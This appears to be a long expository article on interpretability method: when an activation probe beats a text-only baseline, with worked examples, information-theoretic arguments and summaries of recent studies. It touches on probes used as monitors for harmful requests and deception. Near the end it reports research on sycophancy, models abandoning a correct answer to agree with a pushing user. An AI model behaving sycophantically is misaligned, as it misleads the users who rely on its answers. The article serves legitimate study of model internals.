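# Text baselines for activation probes: when a probe result counts as evidence of an internal representation

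## Probes, text classifiers and the claims made from them

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. The label might be whether a request is harmful or whether a statement is true. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Because the model already computes these numbers, running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, where they detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

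Researchers also use probes as scientific evidence. If a probe separates honest answers from deceptive ones, they may conclude that the model represents deception. But the model computes its activations from text, and the text alone may reveal the label. If the harmful requests in a dataset mention bombs and the harmless ones mention recipes, a program that counts words can tell them apart. A text baseline is a classifier that learns from the same labelled examples as the probe but takes only the text as input. If it scores as high as the probe, the probe result is not evidence of anything beyond the text.

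### From text to activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most common kind of model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains in a history of the field. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out what happens in between. The model first looks up a fixed vector, the embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then revises that vector, each layer adding two terms to it:

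$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a_i^l$ depends on the vectors of token $i and all earlier tokens, while the feed-forward term $f_i^l$ is computed separately at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The running sum $h_i^l$ is called the residual stream, and its values are the activations that most probes take as input. Rai and colleagues use "representations" as a synonym for "activations". "Activations" is the safer word for the vectors because the dispute is over whether a model represents a given concept.

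In the prompt "How can I kill a Python process?", the embedding of "kill" is the same as in a murder story. After a few layers, the vector at "process" can reflect the fact that "kill" and "Python" came earlier. The vector at "kill" cannot reflect "Python", because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. Each activation therefore depends on a specific stretch of text, and a fair comparison requires matched access, meaning that the text baseline may read all the text the model had processed at that point and no more.

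### Building a probe

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a typical probe for harmful requests. Its labelled examples are the 450 prompts of XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, which were deliberately written to use the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is labelled safe and "How can I kill a person?" unsafe.

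Tsatsos runs each prompt through the model, picks one layer and averages the vectors of the last eight tokens. Other researchers use the last token alone or average over the whole prompt. In each case a prompt ends up as a single vector $x$ of fixed length, which for the model Llama-3.1-8B means 4,096 numbers. Tsatsos then standardises each coordinate, so that none dominates merely because its values are large, and fits a logistic regression:

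$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per coordinate of $x$, and $b$ is a single offset. Fitting finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels of the training prompts most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The score $w \cdot x + b$ measures how far $x$ lies along one direction in activation space, so moving $x$ at right angles to that direction doesn't change the score.

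With 4,096 weights and 450 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on held-out prompts is informative. Tsatsos holds out whole groups of prompts, keeping each safe type with its unsafe contrast, because the two share alarming words. The layer also has to be chosen without the test prompts, since a researcher who tries every layer on them and reports the best one has used them for training.

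### The same steps with word counts

The text baseline repeats these steps with a different vector. The usual choice is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, the entry for a word is the number of times it occurs in the prompt multiplied by $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of training prompts and $n$ is the number that contain the word.

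Suppose there are only three training prompts. Prompt A is "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe), prompt B is "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe), and prompt C is "How can I greet a person?" (safe).

| Word | Prompts with the word | Rarity weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how, can, I, a | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kill | 2 of 3 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| person | 2 of 3 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
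| Python | 1 of 3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| process | 1 of 3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| greet | 1 of 3 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |

Words that occur in every prompt get zero weight, although common software adds smoothing terms that leave them a small one. Logistic regression then works on these columns exactly as it did on activations. One solution has weights of +10 for "kill" and "person", −5 for the other three words, and an offset of −5. It gives prompt B a score of 3.1, or a probability of about 0.96 of being unsafe, and gives prompts A and C scores of −11.9 and −6.4. The classifier separates the classes perfectly using only word weights and an offset.

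The word-count classifier can't distinguish new prompts that differ only in words absent from its training data. It gives "How can I kill a weed?" and "How can I kill a neighbour?" the same score, −0.95, because neither "weed" nor "neighbour" occurred in training. A probe has different activations for the two prompts and may well rank them correctly. That would improve on the word counts, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence of anything deep, since information about the two words' meanings would be enough. For this reason, *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what models represent about the authorship of a text, includes among its baselines a classifier on the average input embedding of the tokens, taken before the network processes them.

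Counting single words also ignores their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical counts. Researchers recover some of the order with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ adjacent words or characters. Tsatsos tried single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters, and the character runs made the best text classifier. Other baselines use surface features, which are properties a program can measure without understanding the text. One of the text baselines in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is a classifier that uses the question's length, its number of capitalised words, digits and commas, and whether it mentions a year. Even such crude features can separate the classes when the examples in one class are longer than those in the other.

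### Scores

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Tsatsos tested probes on a second set of 2,474 prompts, 655 of them unsafe, so labeling every prompt safe would give an accuracy of 73.5%.

Most studies that compare probes with text classifiers report the AUROC (often just AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two unsafe prompts score 3 and 1 and two safe prompts score 2 and 0, three of the four unsafe-safe pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, however unequal the classes are. The AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which is convenient for research but slightly misleading for practice, because a deployed probe does need one. Kramár and colleagues set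 theirs on a validation set, and a threshold that suits one kind of traffic may be wrong for another.

The gain over text is the probe's score minus that of the strongest text baseline on the same test examples. It depends on where those examples come from. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differs in source or form from the training data. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On the second set, which came from other benchmarks, the gain was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones. Probes, like classifiers that count words, can thus learn features specific to their training data, and testing them on similar data won't reveal this.

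### Four claims that rest on the same number

A high score can stand behind at least four claims about a model, and the word "encodes" covers all of them.

The most modest claim is that a classifier can decode the label from the activations. A held-out score above the majority baseline establishes this. No text baseline can overturn it, because a word counter that does equally well shows only that the label is decodable from the text too. The probe's score means that some direction in activation space predicts the label, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions.

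A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept itself, rather than words or topics that go with it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves that accuracy cannot establish this. In the proof, $T$ is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it does not, $N$ is the same for the food, and the two scores are $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$. Reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 under $s_2$, and the others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1, yet $s_2$ changes whenever the opinion of the food does. Klein also trained probes for service on reviews where the two opinions usually agreed. Several had nearly the same accuracy, but rewriting the food sentence changed their scores by widely different amounts. To support the claim about the concept, a researcher needs test texts in which the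 concept and the features that usually accompany it vary separately, such as edits that change only one of them.

Some researchers also claim that activations hold privileged information, meaning information about the model's behaviour that an outside reader of the same text lacks. A model's own errors are a natural place to look for it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a question's activations into a public part, which any competent reader could work out from the question, and a private part, such as whether the model managed to retrieve the fact. A probe that predicts the model's mistakes might use either part. It is evidence for the private part only if it beats strong outside readers, including probes trained on other language models' activations for the same question. On questions where two models differed in correctness, Ashuach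 and colleagues found a modest advantage of this kind for factual questions and none for mathematics.

The last claim is that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained separately from the model and nothing ties its direction to the model's output. Testing the claim requires changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model behaves differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this for a probe of true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affected the output margin between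 "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing those shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Across five resamplings of the data, the difference was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%. The experiment covers only one model and one task, but it found that many of the features the probe weighted most had little effect on the answers.

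These claims cannot be ranked simply by strength, because a model may use a concept that any reader could find in the text, and it may hold privileged information that never affects its output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ranks similar notions from weak decodability through decodability under changed inputs to steerability, but its scale does not include privileged information.

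A text baseline mainly affects the claims about concepts and about privileged information. If a classifier using word counts performs as well as the probe, the probe result doesn't support either kind of claim. The claims may still be true, because a model can represent the concept of harm well and be tested on a dataset where word counts are enough to identify harmful text.

### Early probes and the control with random labels

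The comparison with text came late in the history of the method. Researchers were training classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties by 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. In one network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% near the end. They stressed that no layer adds information to the image. As an example, they compared a photograph of a lion with a dump of computer code that holds at least as much information about the lion. Only the photograph would warn a person quickly enough to help. On this view, a probe measures how accessible a layer makes information that was already in the input, an idea that the later theory of usable information makes precise. Alain and Bengio also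 found that layers with random, untrained weights cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so an improvement from one layer to the next need not result from learning.

By 2019 the concern had shifted to the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs finds grammar in the activations or learns the task on its own. For instance, it might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Hewitt and Liang tested this with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Grammar and context don't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its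 label. Its accuracy therefore shows how much it can memorise.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real labels, but the network could have got most of its score by memorizing labels. This result is one reason linear probes became the norm.

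*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are artificially easy to memorise, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control. Belinkov's 2022 review in *Computational Linguistics* observes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Sentences, unlike words, rarely recur. A probe that has memorised a random label for "walk" scores better when "walk" appears in the test set, but memorising a random label for a whole prompt doesn't help with any other prompt. A probe trained on shuffled prompt labels will therefore score near chance on held-out prompts, whatever its capacity.

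Researchers can still design a random-label control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two such controls for position, because activations from early in a model's written reasoning succeeded more often than later ones. The first control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and the second shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone can't explain their performance. The wording of the reasoning could still explain the gap, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and label.

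Every control of this type has the same flaw when the concern is that the prompt gives the label away. Random labels are unrelated to the text, so a classifier that only counts words also scores near chance on them, and subtracting that score leaves its advantage over chance on the real labels intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". Results from *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) show how misleading this can be. A probe trained to recognise which of ten emotions a description expressed was right on 63.6% of the test examples. Its shuffled-label control was right on 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, which gives a selectivity of 53 points. TF-IDF with logistic regression, trained on the same descriptions, reached 54.6%, so the probe's gain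 over text was 9 points.

Belinkov's review includes a model trained to predict the label directly from the text, but lists it among the upper bounds, as a measure of the best possible performance. That made sense when researchers were asking how much grammar a network had learned, because grammar is in the text by definition. Once researchers began to claim that probes detect something in the model that a reader of the text would miss, the same classifier became a baseline that probes had to outperform.

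## What theory says the comparison can show

An activation cannot hold more information about a label than the text it comes from. Once training has fixed the model's weights, the prompt $x$ completely determines the activation $h$. For any label $Y$, a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(h;Y) \le I(x;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the input reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about the label. If half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, the uncertainty starts at one bit, and seeing a prompt that determines the label removes all of it. The inequality holds because anyone who has the prompt could run the model and obtain the activation. A text classifier with unlimited computing power and training data would therefore do at least as well as any probe.

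Probes often outperform real text classifiers. A positive gain over text must therefore measure how easily a simple classifier can extract the label, rather than information in this sense. The model's computation can make the label easier or harder to extract.

### Activations preserve the text

The inequality allows activations to hold less information than the text, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that they hold exactly as much. If no two sentences produce the same activations, an ideal observer could recover the sentence from its activations, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

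That paper took the uniqueness of activations as a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for models that read from left to right. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations is enough to rule out the first case, and gradient descent never moves the weights into that set. The proof needs smooth components, so it doesn't cover quantised models, which round their numbers. In billions of comparisons across six models, the team found no two prompts with the same activation.

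Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. At each position, it tries tokens one at a time after the part of the prompt it has already recovered, until one reproduces the observed activation. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone also determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. An activation can therefore contain information that is impractical to extract.

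*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that looking for syntax in activations is, in a sense, pointless, since the answer is known in advance. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information. Their example is a function that gives each sentence a unique whole number. These numbers have as much mutual information with any label as the activations of the language model BERT do, but are much less useful for predicting it.

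### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because an observer with unlimited computation could break the code, but they are worthless to an observer who can't. Their measure of information therefore depends on the observer, represented by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. Each classifier $f$ takes an input and returns a probability for every label. The set must also allow the observer to ignore the input.

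The uncertainty that remains after seeing the input $X$ is the lowest average log loss that any allowed classifier can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Usable information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

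$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the two labels are equally common, so the uncertainty without any input is one bit. If the best linear classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every prompt, the remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls this measure an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and the data-processing inequality applies again.

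The inequality can fail for a restricted set of classifiers. For example, if $t$ is a program that decrypts the messages $X$, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ can be large even though $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is close to zero. Decryption lets a limited observer use information that an ideal observer could already extract from $X$. Similarly, the layers of a language model can make information in the text usable by a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio had made this point informally, using a photograph of a lion as their example.

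The gain over text can now get a precise meaning. Let $B$ be the features that the text baseline uses, such as word counts. Hewitt and colleagues show that if both classifiers come from $\mathcal{V}$ and the score is negative log loss, the difference between their scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y)$$

A positive value means the model's computation makes the label more accessible to simple classifiers than the baseline's features do. Most studies report AUROC, which isn't measured in bits, so their gains correspond only roughly to this quantity.

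Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for inputs with thousands of dimensions. For sets of classifiers of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that typically shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples. The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ still matters, because a very flexible set can overfit and a very simple one can miss the relationship.

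### Which text classifier did the probe beat?

A small example shows how much depends on the baseline. Four prompts describe a meal, and the label is whether the judgement is positive.

| Prompt | "good" | "bad" | "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was good | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| The food was not good | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| The food was bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| The food was not bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |

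The judgement is positive when exactly one of two things is true: the adjective is positive, or the sentence contains "not". Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, XOR for short. A linear classifier on single words has a weight for each word and an offset $b$, which also absorbs the words that all four prompts share. To separate the classes, it must give both positive prompts a score above zero and both negative prompts a score below zero. But the two positive scores add up to

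$$2b + w_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{bad}} + w_{\text{not}}$$

and so do the two negative scores. The same sum would have to be above and below zero, so no choice of weights works. The best logistic regression gives every prompt a probability of 0.5, which means that single words hold zero bits of usable information for linear classifiers, although the text settles the label completely. The AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights are.

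A classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words gets all four prompts right, because it can give positive weights to "was good" and "not bad" and negative weights to "was bad" and "not good". A probe with an AUROC of 1 would therefore have a gain over text of 0.5 against a single-word baseline and 0 against a word-pair baseline.

If a probe beats a text classifier that uses single words, the activations combine words in some way, but the combination may be shallow. Copying information about the previous word to the current position would be enough. A classifier that uses word pairs fails on sentences such as "The food was not, in my opinion, bad", which require a stronger text classifier. The strongest text classifiers are language models trained on the same labels, and they transform the text in much the same way as the model under study. A claim that a probe beats text is therefore incomplete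 unless it specifies the text classifier.

Probes have the same limitation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form. A linear probe can therefore fail on activations from which a more flexible classifier would recover the label.

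### Control functions

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compares activations with a baseline in terms of mutual information. It proposes control functions as an alternative to the random labels of control tasks. A control function $c$ takes an activation and deliberately discards part of what it holds. It might, for instance, keep only the identity of the current word. The gain is the information lost in this step:

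$$G = I(h;Y) - I(c(h);Y) = H(Y \mid c(h)) - H(Y \mid h)$$

The gain equals the conditional mutual information $I(h;Y \mid c(h))$, so it can't be negative. It is the information about $Y$ that the activation $h$ adds for an ideal observer who already knows $c(h)$. Because activations determine the text, they also determine its word counts, so a text baseline that counts words is in principle a control function.

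The paper measured the gain for multilingual BERT on parts of speech in eleven languages. The control was fastText, whose word vectors don't depend on the sentence. Only five languages had a positive gain, and the largest was 8.8% of the initial uncertainty, for Korean. In Turkish, a probe on BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty from 3.03 bits to 0.36, while a probe on fastText vectors reduced it to 0.23.

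That is a negative gain, which the theory rules out. Estimation error explains the result. A trained probe falls short of the best possible one, and the probe on BERT fell further short than the probe on fastText. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the estimate is accurate when the two probes fit their data about equally well. So a probe that scores below the text baseline doesn't prove that the activations are missing information about the label. The researcher may have had too few examples to find the label among thousands of coordinates.

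Better probes would remove this error, but they would also make the comparison less informative about the model. With perfect probes, the gain over single words is the amount that the rest of the sentence reveals about the label. This amount depends only on the language and the labels, so it would be the same for every model that preserves its input. The paper therefore ends by calling for a definition of ease of extraction, which it describes as lacking. It mentions that the theory of usable information, published two months earlier, may provide one.

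### Measuring what activations add

Subtracting one score from another can hide a real contribution. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset contain an explicit cue, such as "bomb" or "recipe", while the other half only imply whether the request is harmful. The text feature $B$ detects only the explicit cues, and the activation feature $h$ detects only the implied information.

| Kind of prompt | Label | $B$ | $h$ | $B + h$ |
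|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explicit | harmless | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Implied | harmful | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Implied | harmless | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each feature alone determines the label for half of the prompts, and the classifier has to guess the rest. Each classifier therefore has an accuracy of 75% and 0.5 bits of usable information, so the gain over text is zero. But a linear classifier that gets both features can add them and label every prompt correctly.

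Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, detects this. They train one classifier on the baseline features together with the activations, and another on the baseline features with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between the two scores estimates the usable information that the activations add to the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

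In the invented dataset, this is 0.5 bits. If $h$ had only copied $B$, the gain over text would still be zero, and the conditional information would also be zero.

The distinction changed a finding about the language model ELMo. Earlier work had found less grammatical information in the second of its two context-sensitive layers than in the first. For parts of speech, subtracting a word-vector baseline gave a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent drop between layers was therefore in information that the word vectors already provided. The pattern was clearer in the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, where part-of-speech information beyond what the word vectors provided persisted into deep layers.

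Conditional probing still depends on the choice of baseline. In the restaurant example, activations that mark each judgement as positive or negative add a full bit of information to a single-word baseline and nothing to a word-pair baseline. The method also gives one classifier thousands of extra coordinates, which makes overfitting more likely when there are only a few hundred prompts. Estimates of the added information on held-out data can be negative, even though in theory the true value can't be.

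### The comparison as evidence

By Bayes' rule, a high probe score should multiply the odds that a model represents a concept by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the score if the model represents the concept, divided by the probability of the score if it doesn't.

Consider a probe that reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Text baseline at 0.95 | Text baseline at 0.55 |
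|---|---|---|
| Probability of the probe's score if the model represents the concept | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the probe's score if it does not | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 47.5 |
| Belief after the result, starting from 50% | 51% | 98% |

The value of 0.90 is high because activations retain much of the input, whether or not the task requires it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed this in *What do your logits know?* (2026), using models that read images as well as text. They gave the models scenes of coloured objects and asked, for example, whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the colours and the number of the other objects almost perfectly, although the question was not about them. If words like "bomb" reveal the label, a probe will probably find them in the activations too, whether or not the model has any concept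 of harm.

When the text classifier barely beats guessing, the probe is unlikely to score high from the wording alone, which is why the table has 0.02 there. But that figure assumes a strong text classifier. On the restaurant prompts, a classifier that uses single words scores 0.5, and one that uses word pairs scores 1. A researcher who tried only single words should therefore consider it quite possible that the probe relies on word pairs. If the probability of a high score without the representation is 0.50 rather than 0.02, the likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to 1.9, and belief that the representation exists rises from 50% to only 66%.

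The text baseline also determines how much a failed probe should lower belief in a representation. If the text baseline scores 0.55, the ratio for a probe score below 0.95 is 0.05 to 0.98, which would cut a belief of 50% to about 5%. If it scores 0.95, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.10, and the belief would fall only to 33%. Researchers can therefore run the text baseline before extracting any activations. If it already scores near the maximum, they will learn little about the concept even from a perfect probe.

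### What a tie leaves open

A tie between the probe and the text baseline doesn't show that the representation is absent, since word counts may be enough to classify the prompts in that dataset. The two can also tie while using entirely different cues, as the classifiers did in the table of explicit and implied prompts. Comparing their results on each prompt would reveal this. Usable information can also be measured for single examples, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* does, and the measure is negative for a prompt on which the classifier would have done better without the input. But even classifiers that agree on every prompt may use different cues, as long as those cues coincide throughout the dataset.

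Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found such a tie in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They had language models write conclusions from logical premises, then used probes to predict from the activations whether each conclusion was correct. With labels based on keyword overlap, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 on new data. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness, reached 0.870. The two tied because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. Adding the activations to the ten features didn't improve the prediction, so the activations contributed nothing further that the classifier could use. Villuri and colleagues write that "None of this shows generation internals are empty", but they add that this experimental design can't show the opposite either.

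One can object that the comparison sets the wrong standard, because a competent reader represents many things that the text makes obvious. The words of a review usually make clear whether it is positive, but a person who reads it surely still forms an idea of the verdict, and a good language model may too. If we required the activations to beat the words, we would refuse to credit the model with a concept merely because the concept is easy to see in the text. The objection applies even more strongly to conditional probing, which credits the activations only with what the baseline can't supply.

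The objection is right about the model, but it doesn't make the probe result stronger evidence. Someone who was 80% sure that the model represents the verdict, perhaps because it answers questions about reviews well, should be 81% sure after the probe ties with the text baseline, given the invented likelihood ratio of 1.06. The belief may be entirely reasonable, but its support comes from the model's answers. Further evidence has to come from other tests, such as using texts in which the usual words don't match the verdict, or changing the activations and finding that the model's answers change. The objection also doesn't support claims of privileged information, because an outside reader doing equally well is direct evidence against them.

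### Labels about the text and labels about the model

Some labels describe the text itself, so a good enough reader can reproduce them. People labeled XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe by reading them, for example. When a probe beats word counts on such a task, the model makes information accessible that a better text classifier could also have found. True and false statements are a less obvious case, because the reader also needs to know the facts. A classifier that counts words can't determine that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, but a well-informed reader knows it is. A probe's gain over the text baseline on this task may reflect facts that the model learned in training.

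Other labels describe what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request or answer a question correctly. The data-processing inequality covers these labels too, since an ideal observer who knew the weights could run the model on the prompt. A real text baseline doesn't have the weights and can learn the model's behaviour only from the training labels. If the model tends to fail at multiplying large numbers, a few hundred labelled questions may be enough for the baseline to associate long digit strings with errors. But labelled questions about other people, however many, won't reveal that the model has the wrong birth year for one obscure composer. The probe's gain over the text baseline therefore depends on the number of training labels, and it should shrink as that number grows, at least where the model's behaviour is regular.

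Mendi and Bent (2026) report an extreme case in *Why2Speak*. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide, without written reasoning, whether to speak or stay silent. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text baseline. The probe's position explains most of this gain. The model outputs its decision as the very next token, so the activations must already contain it in some form, while the text classifier had to learn to imitate the model from examples of its decisions. The result shows that the decision is available inside the model just before it is output, but not that the model represents anything about the conversation that a reader would miss. A probe can beat a text baseline on a behavioural label even if an outside reader with more knowledge could do as well as the probe, which is why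 Ashuach and colleagues compared probes with other language models.

### Matched access during generation

When a language model writes, each new token becomes part of its input. In the notation of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activation at position $t$ reflects only the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$, so the data-processing inequality becomes

$$I(h_t;Y) \le I(x_1,\dots,x_t;Y)$$

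If the model has written 300 tokens of reasoning by position $t$, the text baseline's input should include those tokens as well as the prompt. The activation at $t$ reflects both, so a probe can beat a prompt-only baseline just by picking up what the model wrote.

In Mendi and Bent's study, the reasoning version of the model writes out reasoning about the conversation before it decides whether to speak. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, and a classifier on the input text reached 0.631. The probe's gain of 0.033 is no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

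Subtracting 0.631 from this second probe score would give a gain of 0.345, but that comparison is unfair because the baseline used only the conversation. By then the model might have written that the group had agreed on a wrong deadline and that someone should correct it, and anyone who read that could predict the decision. A fair text baseline for the later activations would use both the conversation and the reasoning. Mendi and Bent give a similar warning about a related probe, which predicts what kind of help the conversation needs. They note that after the reasoning, the activations already contain the explanation the model has just written. The jump from 0.664 to 0.976 fits their conclusion that the decision takes shape during the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the activations contain more information about the decision than the written text does.

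A baseline can also have too much text. Features of a finished answer are a fair comparison only for activations taken after the model has written that answer. For activations taken before the answer, Villuri and colleagues instead used four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt. Even these features predicted correctness on new data better than every probe at that position.

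Matched access also means giving the baseline any hidden instructions. If a conversation starts with a hidden instruction to lie, the model's later activations depend on it, so a baseline given only the model's replies is at a disadvantage. If a probe averages activations over several tokens, the baseline may use all the text up to the last of them. In models such as BERT, which process text in both directions, every activation depends on the whole passage, so the baseline may use all of it wherever the probe is applied.

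## Text classifiers and probes trained on the same examples

On some datasets, a text classifier scores so high that a probe can barely improve on it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines benchmarks for detecting whether a text complies with a rule. In SafePyramid, one of these benchmarks, each example combines a rule with a conversation. A TF-IDF classifier given only the rule reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 at every difficulty level, while one given only the conversation scored exactly 0.5. The rule alone predicts the label, so a classifier can score well without checking whether the conversation breaks it. Such shortcuts exist even when human experts label the examples, as in AIReg-Bench, where word counts reached 0.957. Word counts reached only 0.574 where a program had checked compliance mechanically.

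A probe could therefore gain at most 0.043 over the text baseline on AIReg-Bench, however well the model represented the regulations, and at most 0.426 on the mechanically checked data. Researchers have compared probes with text classifiers ranging from word counts to language models with 70 billion parameters.

### Word counts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether models represent two kinds of sycophancy in the same way. In factual sycophancy, the model accepts a false claim after first correcting it, and in opinion sycophancy, it adopts the user's opinion after first staying neutral. GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation, up to the assistant's first disagreement. The user then pushed back with a stock phrase such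 as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study replied. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and the final datasets held 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations for each model and each kind of sycophancy.

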